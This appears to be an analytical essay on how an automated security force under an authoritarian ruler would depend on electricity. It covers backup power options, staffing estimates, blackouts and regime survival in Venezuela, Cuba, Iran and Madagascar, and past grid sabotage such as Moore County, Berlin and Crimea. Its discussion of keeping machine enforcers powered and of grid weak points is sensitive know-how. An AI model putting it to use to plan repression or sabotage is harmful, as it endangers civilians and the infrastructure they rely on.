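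An automated security force could damage its own power supply. When a data center switches to backup power to protect its computers, it makes the public grid less stable, and the force's cameras and radio masts may still depend on that grid.

### The fire at South Korea's government data center

On September 26, 2025, a backup battery caught fire at the National Information Resources Service, a government data center in Daejeon, South Korea. The public grid had not failed. The fire affected 96 core systems and 647 government services, according to BEST Magazine's *South Korea data centre fire halts 647 government services*. w.media's *South Korea DC fire* (2025) reports that the count later rose to 709. Full recovery took 95 days.

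The data center was moving its batteries out of the computer rooms and into a basement because a 2022 fire at another South Korean data center had convinced managers that this would be safer. Financial News' *BAI* (2026) reports that the contractors illegally subcontracted the work to two firms that weren't registered for electrical construction. Workers dismantled the equipment without fully cutting the power or properly insulating the cable ends. State auditors think sparks between two battery racks started the fire.

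The contractor had warned that help from the manufacturer would be hard to get, and the data center accepted another outside firm without checking its expertise. The battery was past its recommended ten-year life but had reportedly passed an inspection, according to Asia Business Daily's *Another Lithium Battery Accident... Industry on High Alert*.

Security rules had also kept out people who might have noticed the danger. Five months before the fire, an official refused a fire safety inspection because the server rooms were a security zone, according to The Korea Times' *Subcontracting to unlicensed firms blamed for last year's data center fire* (2026). The inspection might not have prevented an accident during battery work months later. But a ruler who distrusts outsiders will be tempted to refuse such inspections, and may not have enough experts of his own to do them.

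The data center's emergency manual also set no target times for restoring its systems. Staff started with the most damaged computer rooms rather than the most important services, and 12 of the 58 top-priority systems took more than three weeks to restore. Auditors put the total cost at 351.1 billion won (about $260 million), nearly six times the data center's own estimate.

### Taking over other people's generators

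A government short of power can also order private companies to use their backup generators. As Winter Storm Fern approached in January 2026, the US energy secretary authorized ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, to call on generators at data centers and other large sites. Two days later, the Department of Energy (2026) issued similar orders for the grid operator PJM and for Duke Energy in the Carolinas. The department's *Energy Secretary Issues Emergency Order to Secure Texas Grid* (2026) estimates that more than 35,000 megawatts of backup capacity sits unused nationwide.

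An emergency order to deploy backup generators doesn't always lead to their use. They ran in Florida in February, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Secretary Issues Emergency Order to Deploy Backup Generation in the Mid-Atlantic* (2026). The grid operator PJM came close to using them during a heat wave on July 2, according to the department's *Order No. 202-26-33A* (2026). That order exempts generators at defense and homeland security sites, emergency call centers and gas pipelines, so security forces could keep their own backup power.

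The unused capacity is about 60 times the 580 megawatts that the automated security force would need, but most of it is probably in the wrong places. A generator at a private data center can free up power for others by reducing the load on the grid, but it can't supply a camera across town if the line between them is dead.

A government may not need the owners' help to start the backup generators at data centers. In one application, PJM (2026) asked that utilities be allowed to disconnect data centers, which would then switch to backup power automatically. Utility dispatchers would still have to open the breakers, and data center staff would have to keep the generators running.

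### Diesel, gas, solar or a reactor?

The power sources a government might install at its own sites differ mainly in how long they can run before they need something from outside. The table gives typical values, which vary a lot with the design.

| Source | Time without deliveries | Fuel chain | Parts likely to stop it | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diesel generators | Hours to about two weeks, depending on the tanks | Refineries, terminals, trucks | Starter batteries, filters, injectors | Mechanics and drivers |
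| Gas turbines | Little time if the pipeline fails, unless they can burn stored oil | Wells, processing plants, pipelines | Turbine blades, burners | Operators, technicians, overhaul crews |
| Solar with batteries | Years, though bad weather can drain the batteries | None | Inverters, battery cells | A few remote operators and traveling technicians |
| Small reactors | Years between refuelings | Uranium enrichment and fuel factories | Specialized pumps, valves, instruments | Licensed operators, specialists, guards |

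Diesel works for short outages but is hard to keep supplied at this scale. A large engine produces about 4 kilowatt-hours per liter, so a 300-megawatt data center would burn 1.8 million liters a day, or 60 tanker loads of 30,000 liters each. To meet the Army's 14-day standard, the site would have to store about 25 million liters.

Gas turbines get their fuel by pipeline, so they don't depend on truck deliveries. Some AI companies have installed them beside their data centers because a grid connection would have taken too long. But a power cut can reduce the gas supply, as it did in Texas in 2021. Turbines that can also burn oil would keep the site running until its oil tanks were empty.

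Solar power with batteries needs no fuel, but it takes a lot of land and equipment. If panels produce a fifth of their maximum output on average, the data center would need 1,500 megawatts of them, covering about 30 square kilometers. Its batteries would have to hold 4,800 megawatt-hours to supply it for 16 hours without useful sunlight, and several times as much for a run of dark winter days. A police station with a large roof and a small load would be much easier to power this way.

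A small reactor could run for years on one load of fuel. The US Army used small reactors at remote bases in the 1960s, including Fort Greely in Alaska. But one 300-megawatt data center would need 60 microreactors of 5 megawatts each. The reactors would also need the staff who are hardest to replace, and a government could buy new fuel from only a few suppliers.

### How many people would it take?

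Suppose a government builds a gas plant for the 300-megawatt data center and 28 diesel plants of 10 megawatts each for everything else. Four jobs at the gas plant need someone around the clock, and each takes five people to cover, for a total of 20. Another 25 people at the gas plant work ordinary days. Operators at three desks in one control room run the diesel plants remotely, and each diesel plant has five technicians.

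The diesel plants burn nearly 1.7 million liters a day, or 56 tanker loads. If each driver delivers two loads a day, 28 drivers are needed on any given day, and the government must employ about 46 to cover weekends and leave.

The lines would need far more workers. The earlier estimate put 200 cameras on each of 50,000 feeders. If the cameras stand 25 meters apart, connecting them takes about 5 kilometers of private line in each feeder's area, or 250,000 kilometers in total. The United States has about 127,400 lineworkers for roughly 10 million kilometers of line, or one for every 78 kilometers. At that ratio, the private lines would need about 3,200 lineworkers.

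| Work | People |
|---|---|
| Data center's gas plant | 45 |
| 28 diesel plants and their control room | 155 |
| Fuel delivery | 46 |
| Maintenance contractors, averaged over the year (assumed) | 30 |
| Private lines | 3,200 |
| Total | about 3,500 |

Lineworkers make up more than 90 percent of the total, so the estimate depends mostly on how much work the lines need. Light cables for cameras might need less work than ordinary power lines, which would lower the total. But the estimate leaves out the lines from the diesel plants to each area, as well as the people who build the network, refine the fuel and make the parts.

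A government could avoid most of these lines by giving each camera a small solar panel and battery. If the batteries lasted eight years, crews would have to replace 1.25 million a year. A two-person crew that replaced 20 a day would replace about 4,500 a year, so the work would take around 560 people.

The radio masts and robot docks would need larger solar panels and batteries, with a diesel generator for bad weather. Suppose a two-person crew visits each of the 50,000 masts every three months, at four visits a day, and each mast also breaks down once a year and takes half a day to repair. That work would take about 670 more people. With the workers at the data center's plant and its contractors, the total is about 1,300 people.

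Running the masts and docks on diesel alone would be much worse. A mast and two robots would empty a 200-liter tank in about a week. If each driver made ten deliveries a day, the government would need about 1,000 drivers to refill the tanks.

The United States uses nearly ten times as much electricity as the country in this estimate. At the US ratio of energy workers to electricity use, that country would have about 20,000 energy workers. The security force would need about a sixth of them if it had private lines and plants, and about 7 percent if it used local solar power. The data center alone would need far fewer.

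### Does leaving the grid end the dependence?

Islanding would protect a data center from many of the problems in Haryana. Strikers at a substation couldn't switch it off, and a fault on a public feeder wouldn't cut its power. The government could vet the 45 people at the gas plant, pay them well and house them on site, as New York housed its grid operators in 2020. That would be much easier than keeping 20,000 energy workers at their jobs across a whole country.

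The plant would still depend on people outside the site. Suppose it has eight 50-megawatt turbines, six of which run at any time, and each needs an overhaul after 25,000 running hours. Two would come due each year. If the overhaul crews refused to come and the operators took overdue turbines out of service, the plant would have no spares after about a year. The operators could instead keep running overdue turbines, but the risk of a breakdown they couldn't repair would grow.

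A ruler could prepare for this by training his own overhaul crews and storing spare parts, including inverters and battery cells for solar sites, although batteries age even in storage. This would probably keep a few large sites running for several years. It would be expensive, and someone would have to test the stored equipment regularly because it might otherwise fail in an emergency.

Solar power with batteries comes closest to ending the dependence because nobody can cut off the sunlight. A remote camera or police post could run this way for years with occasional repairs. A data center could too, if the government had the land and money, but it would need technicians for the cooling, inverters and batteries. If unqualified people do that work, they can shut down a data center even when the grid is working, as the fire in Daejeon showed.

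## Do grid collapses bring down authoritarian governments?

Grid collapses rarely bring down authoritarian governments by themselves. Venezuela's government survived a week-long blackout in 2019, and Cuba's was still in power in November 2026 after about 13 national collapses in two years. In Madagascar, protests over power and water cuts led to the president's fall in October 2025, but only after soldiers joined the protesters. A ruler with an automated security force would have far fewer soldiers who could change sides.

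### How a blackout can help or hurt a ruler

A long blackout spoils food, stops water pumps and closes businesses, and many people blame the government. *Tracking electricity losses and their perceived causes using nighttime light* (2023) combined satellite images of Caracas with Twitter posts from March 2019. Posts that named the president were more negative and more likely to assign blame. This is weak evidence that the blackout turned people against him, because the people who mentioned him may have disliked him already.

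Power cuts can also make policing harder. Imelda and Guo (2024) found in *Crime in the Dark* that ten more hours of power cuts a month in Cape Town were associated with 2.6 percent more crime. Ordinary crime takes up police time, even though it doesn't threaten a government. During Iran's outages in July 2026, police had to direct traffic at some intersections in Tehran where the lights had failed, according to Al Jazeera.

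A grid collapse probably endangers a ruler most through its effect on the people around him. Officers and officials who think the government is about to fall have a reason to abandon it early, and each one who leaves makes its fall more likely.

But a blackout hinders protesters too. After Hurricane Ian cut off Cuba's electricity in September 2022, communications failed almost completely on two nights of protest. One person quoted in elTOQUE's *The Protest Demands in Cuba* (2022) thought the demonstrations could have grown much larger if the internet had stayed on. elTOQUE suggests the government may have cut the internet deliberately, although the power failure could explain at least part of the loss.

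Months of outages can also exhaust people. Someone who spends the day looking for water and food has less time to organize, and some of the people most likely to protest may emigrate instead. A government can keep the power on for the supporters and security forces it depends on.

### Four governments under pressure

The table compares four cases. Governments and journalists pay more attention to outages that lead to protest, so these cases can't show how often a blackout threatens a government.

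| Case | Outages | Protests | Security forces | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Venezuela, 2019 | About a week nationwide, then rationing | Many, especially in opposition areas | Mostly loyal, with one failed uprising | Government survived |
| Cuba, 2024–2026 | About 13 national collapses and long daily cuts | Frequent but mostly local | Loyal | Government in power in November 2026 |
| Iran, 2026 | Rolling cuts of about two hours | Very large, mainly over the economy | Loyal, with thousands killed | Government in power in November 2026 |
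| Madagascar, 2025 | Frequent power and water cuts | Nearly three weeks | Split, with an army unit joining the crowd | President removed |

The length of the outages doesn't predict the outcome. Cuba had by far the worst power supply of the four in 2026, but its protests were much smaller than Iran's. How the security forces behaved fits the outcomes better, though four cases are too few to rule out other explanations.

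### Venezuela rations its electricity

Venezuela's blackout of March 7, 2019, came during a struggle over who was the country's president. Opposition leader Juan Guaidó had taken a rival oath of office in January. The power failure began on the main transmission line from the Guri dam, the country's largest power plant, and the government blamed foreign sabotage. A second large blackout followed on March 25, and the government introduced a power-rationing schedule on April 1.

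Morales-Arilla (2025), in *Autocrats in crisis mode*, a working paper that has not gone through peer review, asks how a ruler should share out the losses from such a shock. Appeasing everyone keeps him in office but is expensive. Appeasing only his supporters costs less, because they have no political grievance on top of the economic one, but the opposition will then protest and might overthrow him. Leaving out the cost of repression, which the full model includes, he should look after only his supporters if:

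chance of overthrow × value of staying in office < extra cost of appeasing opponents

After a severe blackout, a ruler has to give people more to appease them, because they have lost more. Holding office is also worth less to him, because a poorer country leaves less for him to take. Both changes push him toward favoring his supporters and using force against everyone else.

To test this, Morales-Arilla used satellite images to measure how much each area's lights dimmed during the first five days of the blackout. He measured support for the regime by the 2012 vote for Hugo Chávez, President Nicolás Maduro's predecessor. He compared 1,076 parishes, the smallest administrative areas, leaving out Caracas because the capital gets special treatment. For protests and deaths, he compared municipalities, which are larger.

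The next table uses his estimates to show the effect of a blackout that is one standard deviation more severe in three kinds of area. A standard deviation measures how much areas typically differ from the average. Low and high support are one standard deviation below and above the average.

| Effect of a more severe blackout | Low support | Average support | High support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of escaping rationing (percentage points) | −7.7 | −4.3 | −0.8 |
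| Light at night | −3.4% | −2.0% | −0.5% |
| Protests per municipality each week | +1.0 | +0.2 | −0.7 |
| Deaths from repression per municipality each month | +0.21 | +0.02 | −0.17 |

Areas hit hard by the blackout were more likely to face rationing, but this hardly applied where the regime had strong support. The layout of the grid probably doesn't explain the difference, because Morales-Arilla controlled for each parish's nearest substation and its distance from the Guri dam. The result also held when he controlled for mobile coverage, military barracks and oil production.

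The evidence on protests is weaker than the evidence on deaths. The difference in protests between areas of low and high support is statistically significant only at the 10 percent level, a weaker standard than the usual 5 percent. The negative numbers in the last column may also come from the method, which assumes that the effect changes in a straight line as support rises. Satellite images can show that an area went dark but not why, so less light after April could mean a weaker local economy or just that the government had switched the power off.

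Protests in the affected opposition areas rose most between four and nine weeks after the first blackout. Rationing had started by then, so people may have reacted more to the unequal cuts than to the original failure. But Guaidó's supporters were also preparing for a confrontation, which came on April 30 in a failed military uprising. Maduro stayed in power until US forces captured him in January 2026 in a raid that involved a power cut in Caracas.

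A comparison between areas suggests that rationing helped confine the unrest to places that already opposed Maduro. It can't show whether the blackout made his overthrow more likely, because it measures only where the protests and deaths occurred.

A ruler who depended on automated security forces would have trouble copying this policy, because the cameras, docks and radio masts he needed most would be on the same feeders as the opposition's homes.

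### Cuba's repeated collapses

Cuba's grid collapsed on October 18, 2024, and Hurricane Oscar struck two days later. Many families lost most of the little food they had, and rare protests followed, according to a New Humanitarian report republished by CounterVortex. By July 6, 2026, Cuba had had three national blackouts that year and eight since late 2024 (Caribbean360's *Cuba's national electric grid collapses again, sparking spontaneous protests* (2026)).

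There were five more collapses by September 18, if El Diario NY's *Cuba sufre su octavo apagón nacional en el año tras una falla* (2026) is right that the September collapse was the eighth of 2026. That would bring the total to 13 in less than two years. The September blackout started when a single 220-kilovolt line tripped. The Rio Times' *Cuba Grid Fails Again in 2 Eastern Provinces* (2026) reports that another line failure cut off the eastern provinces of Santiago de Cuba and Guantánamo on October 25, when the country already had a shortfall of more than 1,700 megawatts.

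Long power cuts continued between the collapses. In June 2026, Havana went without power for 12 to 22 hours a day, and some neighborhoods for 31 hours in a row, according to CiberCuba's *Cacerolazo on Carlos III* (2026). People protested by banging pots in the streets, including a few blocks from the Communist Party's headquarters in Santiago de Cuba.

These protests have been frequent but mostly small. ACLED, a group that tracks political violence and protest, describes a surge in demonstrations in March 2026 and another in May, when hundreds of Havana residents protested after the energy minister said that oil reserves had run out (*How are power outages fueling unrest in Cuba?*, 2026). It also reports some looting, clashes with police and a fire at a museum honoring the leaders of the revolution, but describes the demonstrations as mainly peaceful.

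The security forces have sometimes let people protest. Police looked on as crowds in Santiago de Cuba demanded electricity and food in March 2024, according to Stars and Stripes (2024). But Cubans remember the broad crackdown after July 2021, when thousands joined the largest anti-government protests since the 1959 revolution. That memory probably helps keep demonstrations local even when the police hold back.

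Officials also seem to calm protests by restoring power where they occur. In Cojímar, in eastern Havana, residents protested after more than 20 hours without electricity and got some of it back (CiberCuba's *Blackout in Cojímar sparks protest and forces the regime to restore electricity*). In November 2026, people in the Boyeros district of Havana set fire to a bridge after more than a week without power. *Residents of Calabazar, Boyeros Take to Streets After Prolonged Power Outage* (Salinas, 2026) reports that the electricity returned soon afterward and that party officials and Interior Ministry forces arrived.

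Both outlets are critical of the government, and Salinas relied on videos from social media. The power might also have come back without the protests. If officials do restore power in response to protests, they can easily end one by reconnecting that neighborhood and leaving another in the dark, but people in other neighborhoods then learn that protest works.

There is less evidence about the power supply to the regime's own buildings. Michael Waltz, the US ambassador to the United Nations, claimed in July 2026 that the dictatorship always seemed to have enough energy. This was a political accusation, and NTN24's *Las protestas estallan en Cuba ante el tercer apagón eléctrico nacional* (2026) cites no evidence for it. President Miguel Díaz-Canel told Cubans to direct their pot-banging at the United States, which had blocked fuel shipments since January.

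By late afternoon on July 6, the utility had restored enough power to meet about 1 percent of Havana's demand, and it sent that power to hospitals and food producers. *Cuba Faces Prolonged Blackout Nearly 24 Hours After National Grid Collapse* (Vasquez, 2026) reports that much of the country was still dark almost 24 hours after the collapse. An automated security force in Havana would have competed with those hospitals for the first few megawatts. Backup generators might not have powered it for long, since many Cubans with generators had no fuel.

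### Shortages and protests in Iran

Iran had much shorter power cuts than Cuba in 2026 but far deadlier protests. Economic hardship set off demonstrations in January and February, which ended after security forces killed thousands of people and arrested more, according to the Associated Press story *War-weary Iranians face cuts in electricity, heating gas and even bread*, published in Arab News.

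Power cuts may have added to the anger, because fuel shortages at power plants had forced the government to ration electricity in recent years. Hürriyet Daily News' *Iran to ration electricity as war hits energy network* (2026) reports that repeated blackouts had frustrated the public and closed government offices. But the Associated Press attributes the protests to the economy in general, so they can't count as an uprising over outages.

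The power supply got worse after the protests ended. Israel and the United States began attacking Iran in late February, and Iranian officials said the attacks had targeted more than 2,000 points on the electricity network (Altawell, 2026, *Iran warns of possible power cuts in coming heatwaves*). By July, the head of the national electricity company said the grid had lost about 4,200 megawatts of capacity, according to Al Jazeera. Hospitals ran on backup power when the neighborhoods around them lost electricity.

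New rolling power cuts began on November 22. In Tehran they lasted two hours, three times a week. President Masoud Pezeshkian appeared on state television at his desk in near darkness to encourage people to save electricity. Teachers, nurses and others had held scattered protests over pay, which the Associated Press described as apolitical.

It is too early to say whether the winter shortages will bring larger protests. They hadn't by late November, but that is weak evidence that Iranians accept the shortages, because the killings at the start of the year would make anyone hesitate to protest. War can also rally some people behind a government they otherwise dislike, and gives the government an enemy to blame.

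### Most blackouts don't cause uprisings

In *Lights Out*, Johansmeyer (2025) argues that even very large blackouts seldom lead to violence. The 2003 blackout in North America affected 50 million people for at least 29 hours with minimal looting and no unrest. More than a million households in Louisiana lost power after Hurricane Ida in 2021, many for over a week in extreme heat, also without unrest. New York had a costly riot during its 1977 blackout but not during a similar one in 1965.

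Johansmeyer thinks that whether a blackout leads to unrest depends more on existing grievances than on the blackout's size or length. The best predictor of unrest after a disaster is earlier unrest in the same place. Highly repressive governments tend to suppress unrest, and democracies give people other ways to complain. The risk seems to be highest under governments between these two, where people can organize but have little hope of changing policy through elections or the courts.

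Johansmeyer's evidence may not fully apply to a place like Cuba. Most of his cases are American, and several are storms, in which people can see that nature caused the damage and expect help. He also counts only unrest that is violent or openly political, which would exclude most of the pot-banging in Havana. Researchers also disagree widely about how often disasters lead to unrest. Johansmeyer counts 22 cases worldwide since 1970, while two earlier studies found 176 and 225.

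South Africa, a democracy, shows a closer link between chronic outages and protest. Municipal IQ, a company that monitors local government, found that complaints about electricity and water drove a sharp rise in protests in early 2023. About half of the water protests were about shortages that power cuts had directly caused, according to Daily Maverick (2023). When the power supply improved the next year, the company expected protests to fall if the improvement lasted (Daily Maverick (2024)). The analysis doesn't rule out other causes, but the protesters' complaints make the link plausible. Protesting over services is much less dangerous in South Africa than in Cuba or Iran, so the same outages might lead fewer people to protest under a dictatorship.

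Electricity can also reduce political activity. *Is there an Anti-politics of Electricity?* used surveys of about 160,000 people in 36 African countries from 2002 to 2015 and found that people with access to the grid took part in politics less than people without it, as measured by voting, contacting officials and joining in collective action. This fits the idea that a ruler can discourage political activity by keeping the power on, which would give him a reason to favor the groups he most fears when supplying electricity. However, the comparison doesn't show what happens when a connected household loses its supply.

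Rulers may not fear the people who lose electricity most often. *Underpowered*, a study of rolling blackouts in Africa, argues that the blackouts fall mostly on the poor, for both economic and political reasons. That leaves wealthier people and officials, whose defection would often hurt the government most, with less personal reason to turn against it.

### Failing governments also neglect their grids

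The same problems can cause a grid to collapse and a government to fall, such as corrupt officials stealing maintenance money or a bankrupt treasury being unable to pay for fuel and spare parts. UNU-WIDER's *Watts happening to work?* attributes South Africa's power cuts to poor planning, lack of money, corruption and old coal plants. In Myanmar, the junta worsened a staff shortage by dismissing electricity workers who had gone on strike. Outages in such countries may therefore be a symptom of a failing government as well as a cause of its problems.

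A made-up example shows how misleading this can be. Suppose 20 of 100 countries have weak governments. Over ten years, each weak government has a 50 percent chance of a grid collapse and a 20 percent chance of falling. For each of the other 80, the chances are 5 percent and 2 percent. Suppose also that a collapse has no effect on whether a government falls.

| Countries | Weak governments | Other governments | Expected number that fall | Share that fall |
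|---|---|---|---|---|
| With a grid collapse | 10 | 4 | 2.1 | 15% |
| Without a grid collapse | 10 | 76 | 3.5 | 4% |

Governments with a grid collapse would fall nearly four times as often as those without one, even though the collapses caused none of the falls. A researcher who only compared countries could easily conclude that blackouts bring down governments.

Foreign pressure can also make it hard to isolate the political effect of blackouts. The US fuel blockade has reduced Cuba's electricity supply and damaged its economy in other ways. Cuba needs just over 100,000 barrels of oil a day and produces about 40,000, so transport and farming would be short of fuel even if the grid worked perfectly. In Iran, the war damaged power plants and the rest of the economy at the same time.

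Morales-Arilla avoids part of this problem by comparing areas of one country that had the same government but lost different amounts of electricity. Before the blackout, protests followed similar trends in the areas it later hit hard and those it hit lightly, which makes it more likely that the outages and rationing caused the later difference in protests. But a similar study could hardly show whether outages bring down national governments, because all areas of a country lose their government at once.

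### Madagascar's soldiers change sides

Protests over power and water cuts began in Antananarivo, the capital of Madagascar, on September 25, 2025. Young people organized many of them without a central leader. President Andry Rajoelina dismissed his prime minister within days, but the protesters wanted Rajoelina himself to resign. Twenty-two people died in the unrest and more than 100 were injured.

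On October 11, soldiers from an army unit called CAPSAT joined the crowds and called on the security forces to refuse orders. The next day, CAPSAT claimed control of the armed forces. It said gendarmes, members of the country's military police, had shot dead one of its soldiers. But on October 13, gendarmes who supported the protests took control of their own force. Rajoelina fled the country, and parliament impeached him on October 14. Three days later, CAPSAT's colonel, Michael Randrianirina, became president. He listed investigating the power and water company, Jirama, among his first three priorities.

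The outages brought people onto the streets, but people were also angry about corruption and falling living standards. The government survived more than two weeks of protest until CAPSAT, an army unit, turned against it. CAPSAT had also mutinied in 2009, which helped bring Rajoelina to power. Similar outages might not have brought down the government in a country whose army had no history of intervening in politics.

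Madagascar is also a doubtful example of an authoritarian government. Rajoelina won re-election in 2023 with 59 percent of the vote, though turnout was only 46 percent and unrest delayed the election. His government was probably closer to the mixed kind that Johansmeyer considers most at risk than to Cuba's or Iran's.

### What if the enforcers were machines?

Soldiers have reasons to change sides that robots don't. A soldier may have a brother in the crowd, and his own family goes without water when the pumps stop. He may also think the president is about to fall and want to be on the winning side. A robot that follows its software would keep carrying out orders as long as it had power and a working radio link.

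Replacing soldiers also reduces the number of people whose refusal could start a mutiny. If each of a country's units has the same independent chance of changing sides, then:

chance that at least one changes sides = 1 − (1 − chance for each unit) ^ (number of units)

If each of 20 units has an independent 5 percent chance of mutinying, the chance that at least one does is about 64 percent. If three people control all the machines and each has the same 5 percent chance, the total falls to about 14 percent. These chances aren't actually independent, since soldiers watch what others do, and one mutinous unit may fail if the rest resist. But with only three people in control, the ruler would have far fewer people to watch and could choose them for loyalty.

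Each of those few people could be more dangerous. Someone who controls the software for a whole force could stop all of it or turn it against the ruler, while a colonel commands only his own troops. CAPSAT handled logistics, personnel and technical work rather than front-line combat, and the technicians who maintain robots and run data centers would have similar jobs. They could refuse to work or disable machines, but unlike CAPSAT, they might not have the weapons to take over the capital.

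A more reliable force could also make a ruler less willing to share electricity. In Morales-Arilla's model, a ruler has more reason to look after only his supporters when he is less likely to be overthrown. A ruler who trusted his machines to contain the protests might therefore leave opposition districts without power for longer, except for what his equipment there needed.

Rolling power cuts like those in Tehran would probably do little to a force with backup power, but a grid collapse as long as Cuba's in July 2026 could stop most of it. Protesters would then have an opportunity even if no soldiers changed sides, though it might last only until the power returned.

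The ruler could keep some human troops for those hours, but those troops could do what CAPSAT did. It wouldn't take many of them, since sixty troops deposed Dahomey's president in 1967.

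## How much can a few saboteurs achieve?

Small groups of saboteurs have cut off electricity to tens of thousands of people for days, and in Crimea in 2015 saboteurs cut it off to more than a million. Sabotage has rarely got them what they wanted from a government, and years of it in El Salvador and Peru did not put the insurgents in power. How long an outage lasts depends mainly on repair crews, spare equipment and alternative routes for the electricity, so the same damage would hurt a government more if it had lost its repair workers.

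### Five attacks

The table compares five well-known attacks. Attacks that cause long outages get the most attention, so these five probably achieved more than an ordinary act of sabotage does.

| Attack | People involved | Cut off | Time to restore supply | Known cost | Political result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metcalf, California, April 2013 | Unknown | Few or none | Rerouted quickly | Over $15 million in damage | New US security standard |
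| Crimea, November 2015 | Unknown | 1.5 to 2 million people | 11 days to two weeks, in part | No reliable total | Ukraine made the blockade official, Russia kept Crimea |
| Moore County, North Carolina, December 2022 | Unknown | Over 45,000 customers | About four days | $4.55 million in repairs | More spending on security |
| Berlin, September 2025 | Four under investigation | About 50,000 customers | About 60 hours | €30–70 million for local firms | Plans for a stronger local network |
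| Berlin, January 2026 | Unknown | About 45,000 households and 2,200 businesses | About 100 hours | Nearly €900,000 in hotel bills alone | Mayor gave up his candidacy |

This evidence is weakest on the number of people involved. Investigators have not publicly established how many took part in any of the five attacks. Small groups seem likely, since a large one would be harder to keep secret.

### Damage without a blackout

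The Metcalf attack damaged a substation, but the utility quickly rerouted power around it and nearby power plants increased their output. There was no major blackout, although repairs took nearly a month, according to the Los Angeles Times (2014). The damage cost more than $15 million, according to *Utility Attacks* (2014), published by ASIS, an association of security professionals.

The attackers made no known political demand, and the main result was better protection of the grid. The Congressional Research Service's *NERC Standards for Bulk Power Physical Security* (2018) treats the attack as a turning point. Regulators approved a mandatory security standard the year after the attack. According to the Service's *Electric Grid Physical Security*, the standard requires the owners of critical sites to assess the risks and carry out security plans.

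Some plots do no damage. In February 2023, US authorities charged two people with conspiring to attack substations around Baltimore. They were arrested before they could act.

### Moore County

The attack in Moore County, North Carolina, damaged two substations on December 3, 2022. More than 45,000 customers lost power at the peak, and almost all households had it back by the evening of December 7, according to WFDD's *Power restored to North Carolina county affected by shooting* (2022). One woman died after the outage interrupted her oxygen treatment. ABC11's *Moore County substation shooting attack still unsolved 3 years later* (2025) reports that the police had no new leads three years after the attack.

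Nobody has established why the attackers did it, so the government had no demand to meet or refuse. Mark Aysta of Duke Energy, the owner, told Congress in written answers that the company paid $4.55 million for repairs and planned to spend $535 million over four years on substation security across six states (Aysta 2023, in *Questions for the Record*). The security program would cost nearly 120 times as much as the repairs, though it would also protect many other sites. Customers pay for both through their electricity rates.

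### Berlin in 2025 and 2026

An attack in September 2025 caused a power outage of about 60 hours in southeastern Berlin (Volksstimme, *Ermittlungen zu Stromausfall noch bei Polizei*). A statement that police considered authentic named the technology firms at the Adlershof science park as the target. The firms lost between €30 million and €70 million, but few of the more than 1,300 considered leaving Berlin. Revenue at the park grew by about 5 percent that year, and its manager described the firms' reaction as defiance (Berliner Abendblatt, *Bis zu 70 Millionen Euro Stromausfallschäden in Adlershof*). The manager has an interest in making the park look resilient, but employment there also rose. A year after the attack, investigators still had four suspects (*Anschlag auf Strom in Adlershof*, 2026).

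A larger political crisis followed the arson attack of January 3, 2026, in southwest Berlin. About 100,000 people lost power, and 74 care homes were among the sites affected, according to *Consequences of the Berlin blackout* (2026), an analysis by the Polish research institute OSW. It was the city's longest power cut since 1945. RTL's *Mega-Blackout in Berlin kostet 900.000 Euro!* (2026) reports that the city later repaid nearly €900,000 in hotel costs.

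A far-left network called Vulkangruppe (Volcano Group) claimed responsibility. It said it was targeting the fossil fuel industry and did not aim to cause outages. The group apologized to the area's less wealthy residents, according to the German broadcaster DW (2026). By 2024, the authorities knew of 11 sets of offenses that the network had claimed since 2011 (Süddeutsche Zeitung's *Nach Angriff auf Stromnetz*). OSW describes it as a collection of independent cells, which makes it hard to investigate. The media speculated about help from a foreign state, but German security services thought this unlikely. In July 2026, *Tatverdächtige identifiziert* (Mandurino, 2026) reported that investigators had identified suspects.

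The blackout helped end Mayor Kai Wegner's leadership. He played tennis on the day of the attack and made false statements about how he had managed the crisis. He gave up his party's lead candidacy in July under internal pressure, according to Berliner Abendblatt's *Regierungschef Wegner holt Direktmandat in Spandau*. Süddeutsche Zeitung's *Abgeordnetenhauswahl in Berlin 2026* (2026) also links his withdrawal to his handling of the outage and his misleading account of it.

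In the September election, Wegner's party, the CDU, fell 9.4 points to 18.8 percent, and his coalition lost its majority (Deutschlandfunk's *Wahl in Berlin* (2026)). The blackout may have contributed, but the result alone doesn't show whether it did, because voters also cared about housing costs, national politics and other issues. The damage to Wegner also came largely from his own conduct. A mayor who had visited the area promptly and told the truth might have become more popular after the same outage.

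An authoritarian ruler doesn't face that kind of election, and he can stop newspapers from reporting where he spent the afternoon. Rivals inside his government could still use a badly managed blackout against him, much as Wegner's party pushed him aside.

The attacks in Berlin continued. In October 2026, a previously unknown group claimed responsibility for an arson attack that had apparently caused an outage in the Marzahn district, according to Steinmüller (2026) in *Stromnetzsabotage in Berlin*.

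### Crimea

Russia annexed Crimea from Ukraine in 2014, but the peninsula still got most of its electricity from mainland Ukraine. In November 2015, unidentified saboteurs destroyed the connection. The outage affected some 2 million people according to The Moscow Times' *Crimea Official Says Ukraine Has Cut off Power Again* (2015), or at least 1.5 million according to another report, republished by KHPG, a Ukrainian human rights group.

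Activists from Crimea's Tatar minority and Ukrainian nationalist groups then kept repair crews away from the damaged lines. The Tatar activists denied causing the damage. Jarábik (2015) writes in *The Crimea Blackout* that their formal demands on Russia included freeing political prisoners and lifting restrictions on the media. He thinks their real target was the Ukrainian government, which still allowed trade with Crimea.

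By that measure, they partly succeeded. Within days, Ukraine's president announced an official blockade. The activists had already been blocking trade for two months, so the sabotage may only have hurried a decision the government already found convenient. The sabotage also harmed Ukraine, where four power plants, two of them nuclear, had to cut output because they could no longer deliver all their electricity.

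Russia kept Crimea. It flew in generators to supply major cities and Russian Navy sites, although a Russian official said on November 23 that the peninsula could meet only about 30 percent of its electricity needs. An undersea cable then ended the 11-day blackout, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia Restores Crimea Power Supplies*. By the end of the year, Crimea's dependence on Ukrainian electricity had fallen from 70–80 percent to about 25 percent, according to Eurasia Daily Monitor's *Ukraine Stops Power Supply to Russian-Annexed Crimea* (2016).

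Shortages continued after a second act of sabotage on December 31. Ukraine repaired the line quickly but didn't switch it back on, because the supply contract had expired. On January 3, Crimea had only 930 of the 1,350 megawatts it needed, or 69 percent. The Ukrainian government chose to cause this part of the shortage and could prolong it for as long as it liked.

The Crimean case suggests that a territory supplied mainly from outside is much more exposed than a city district, but that a determined government with money and the backing of a powerful state can reduce that exposure within weeks. A poorer and more isolated ruler would need much longer.

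### El Salvador and Peru

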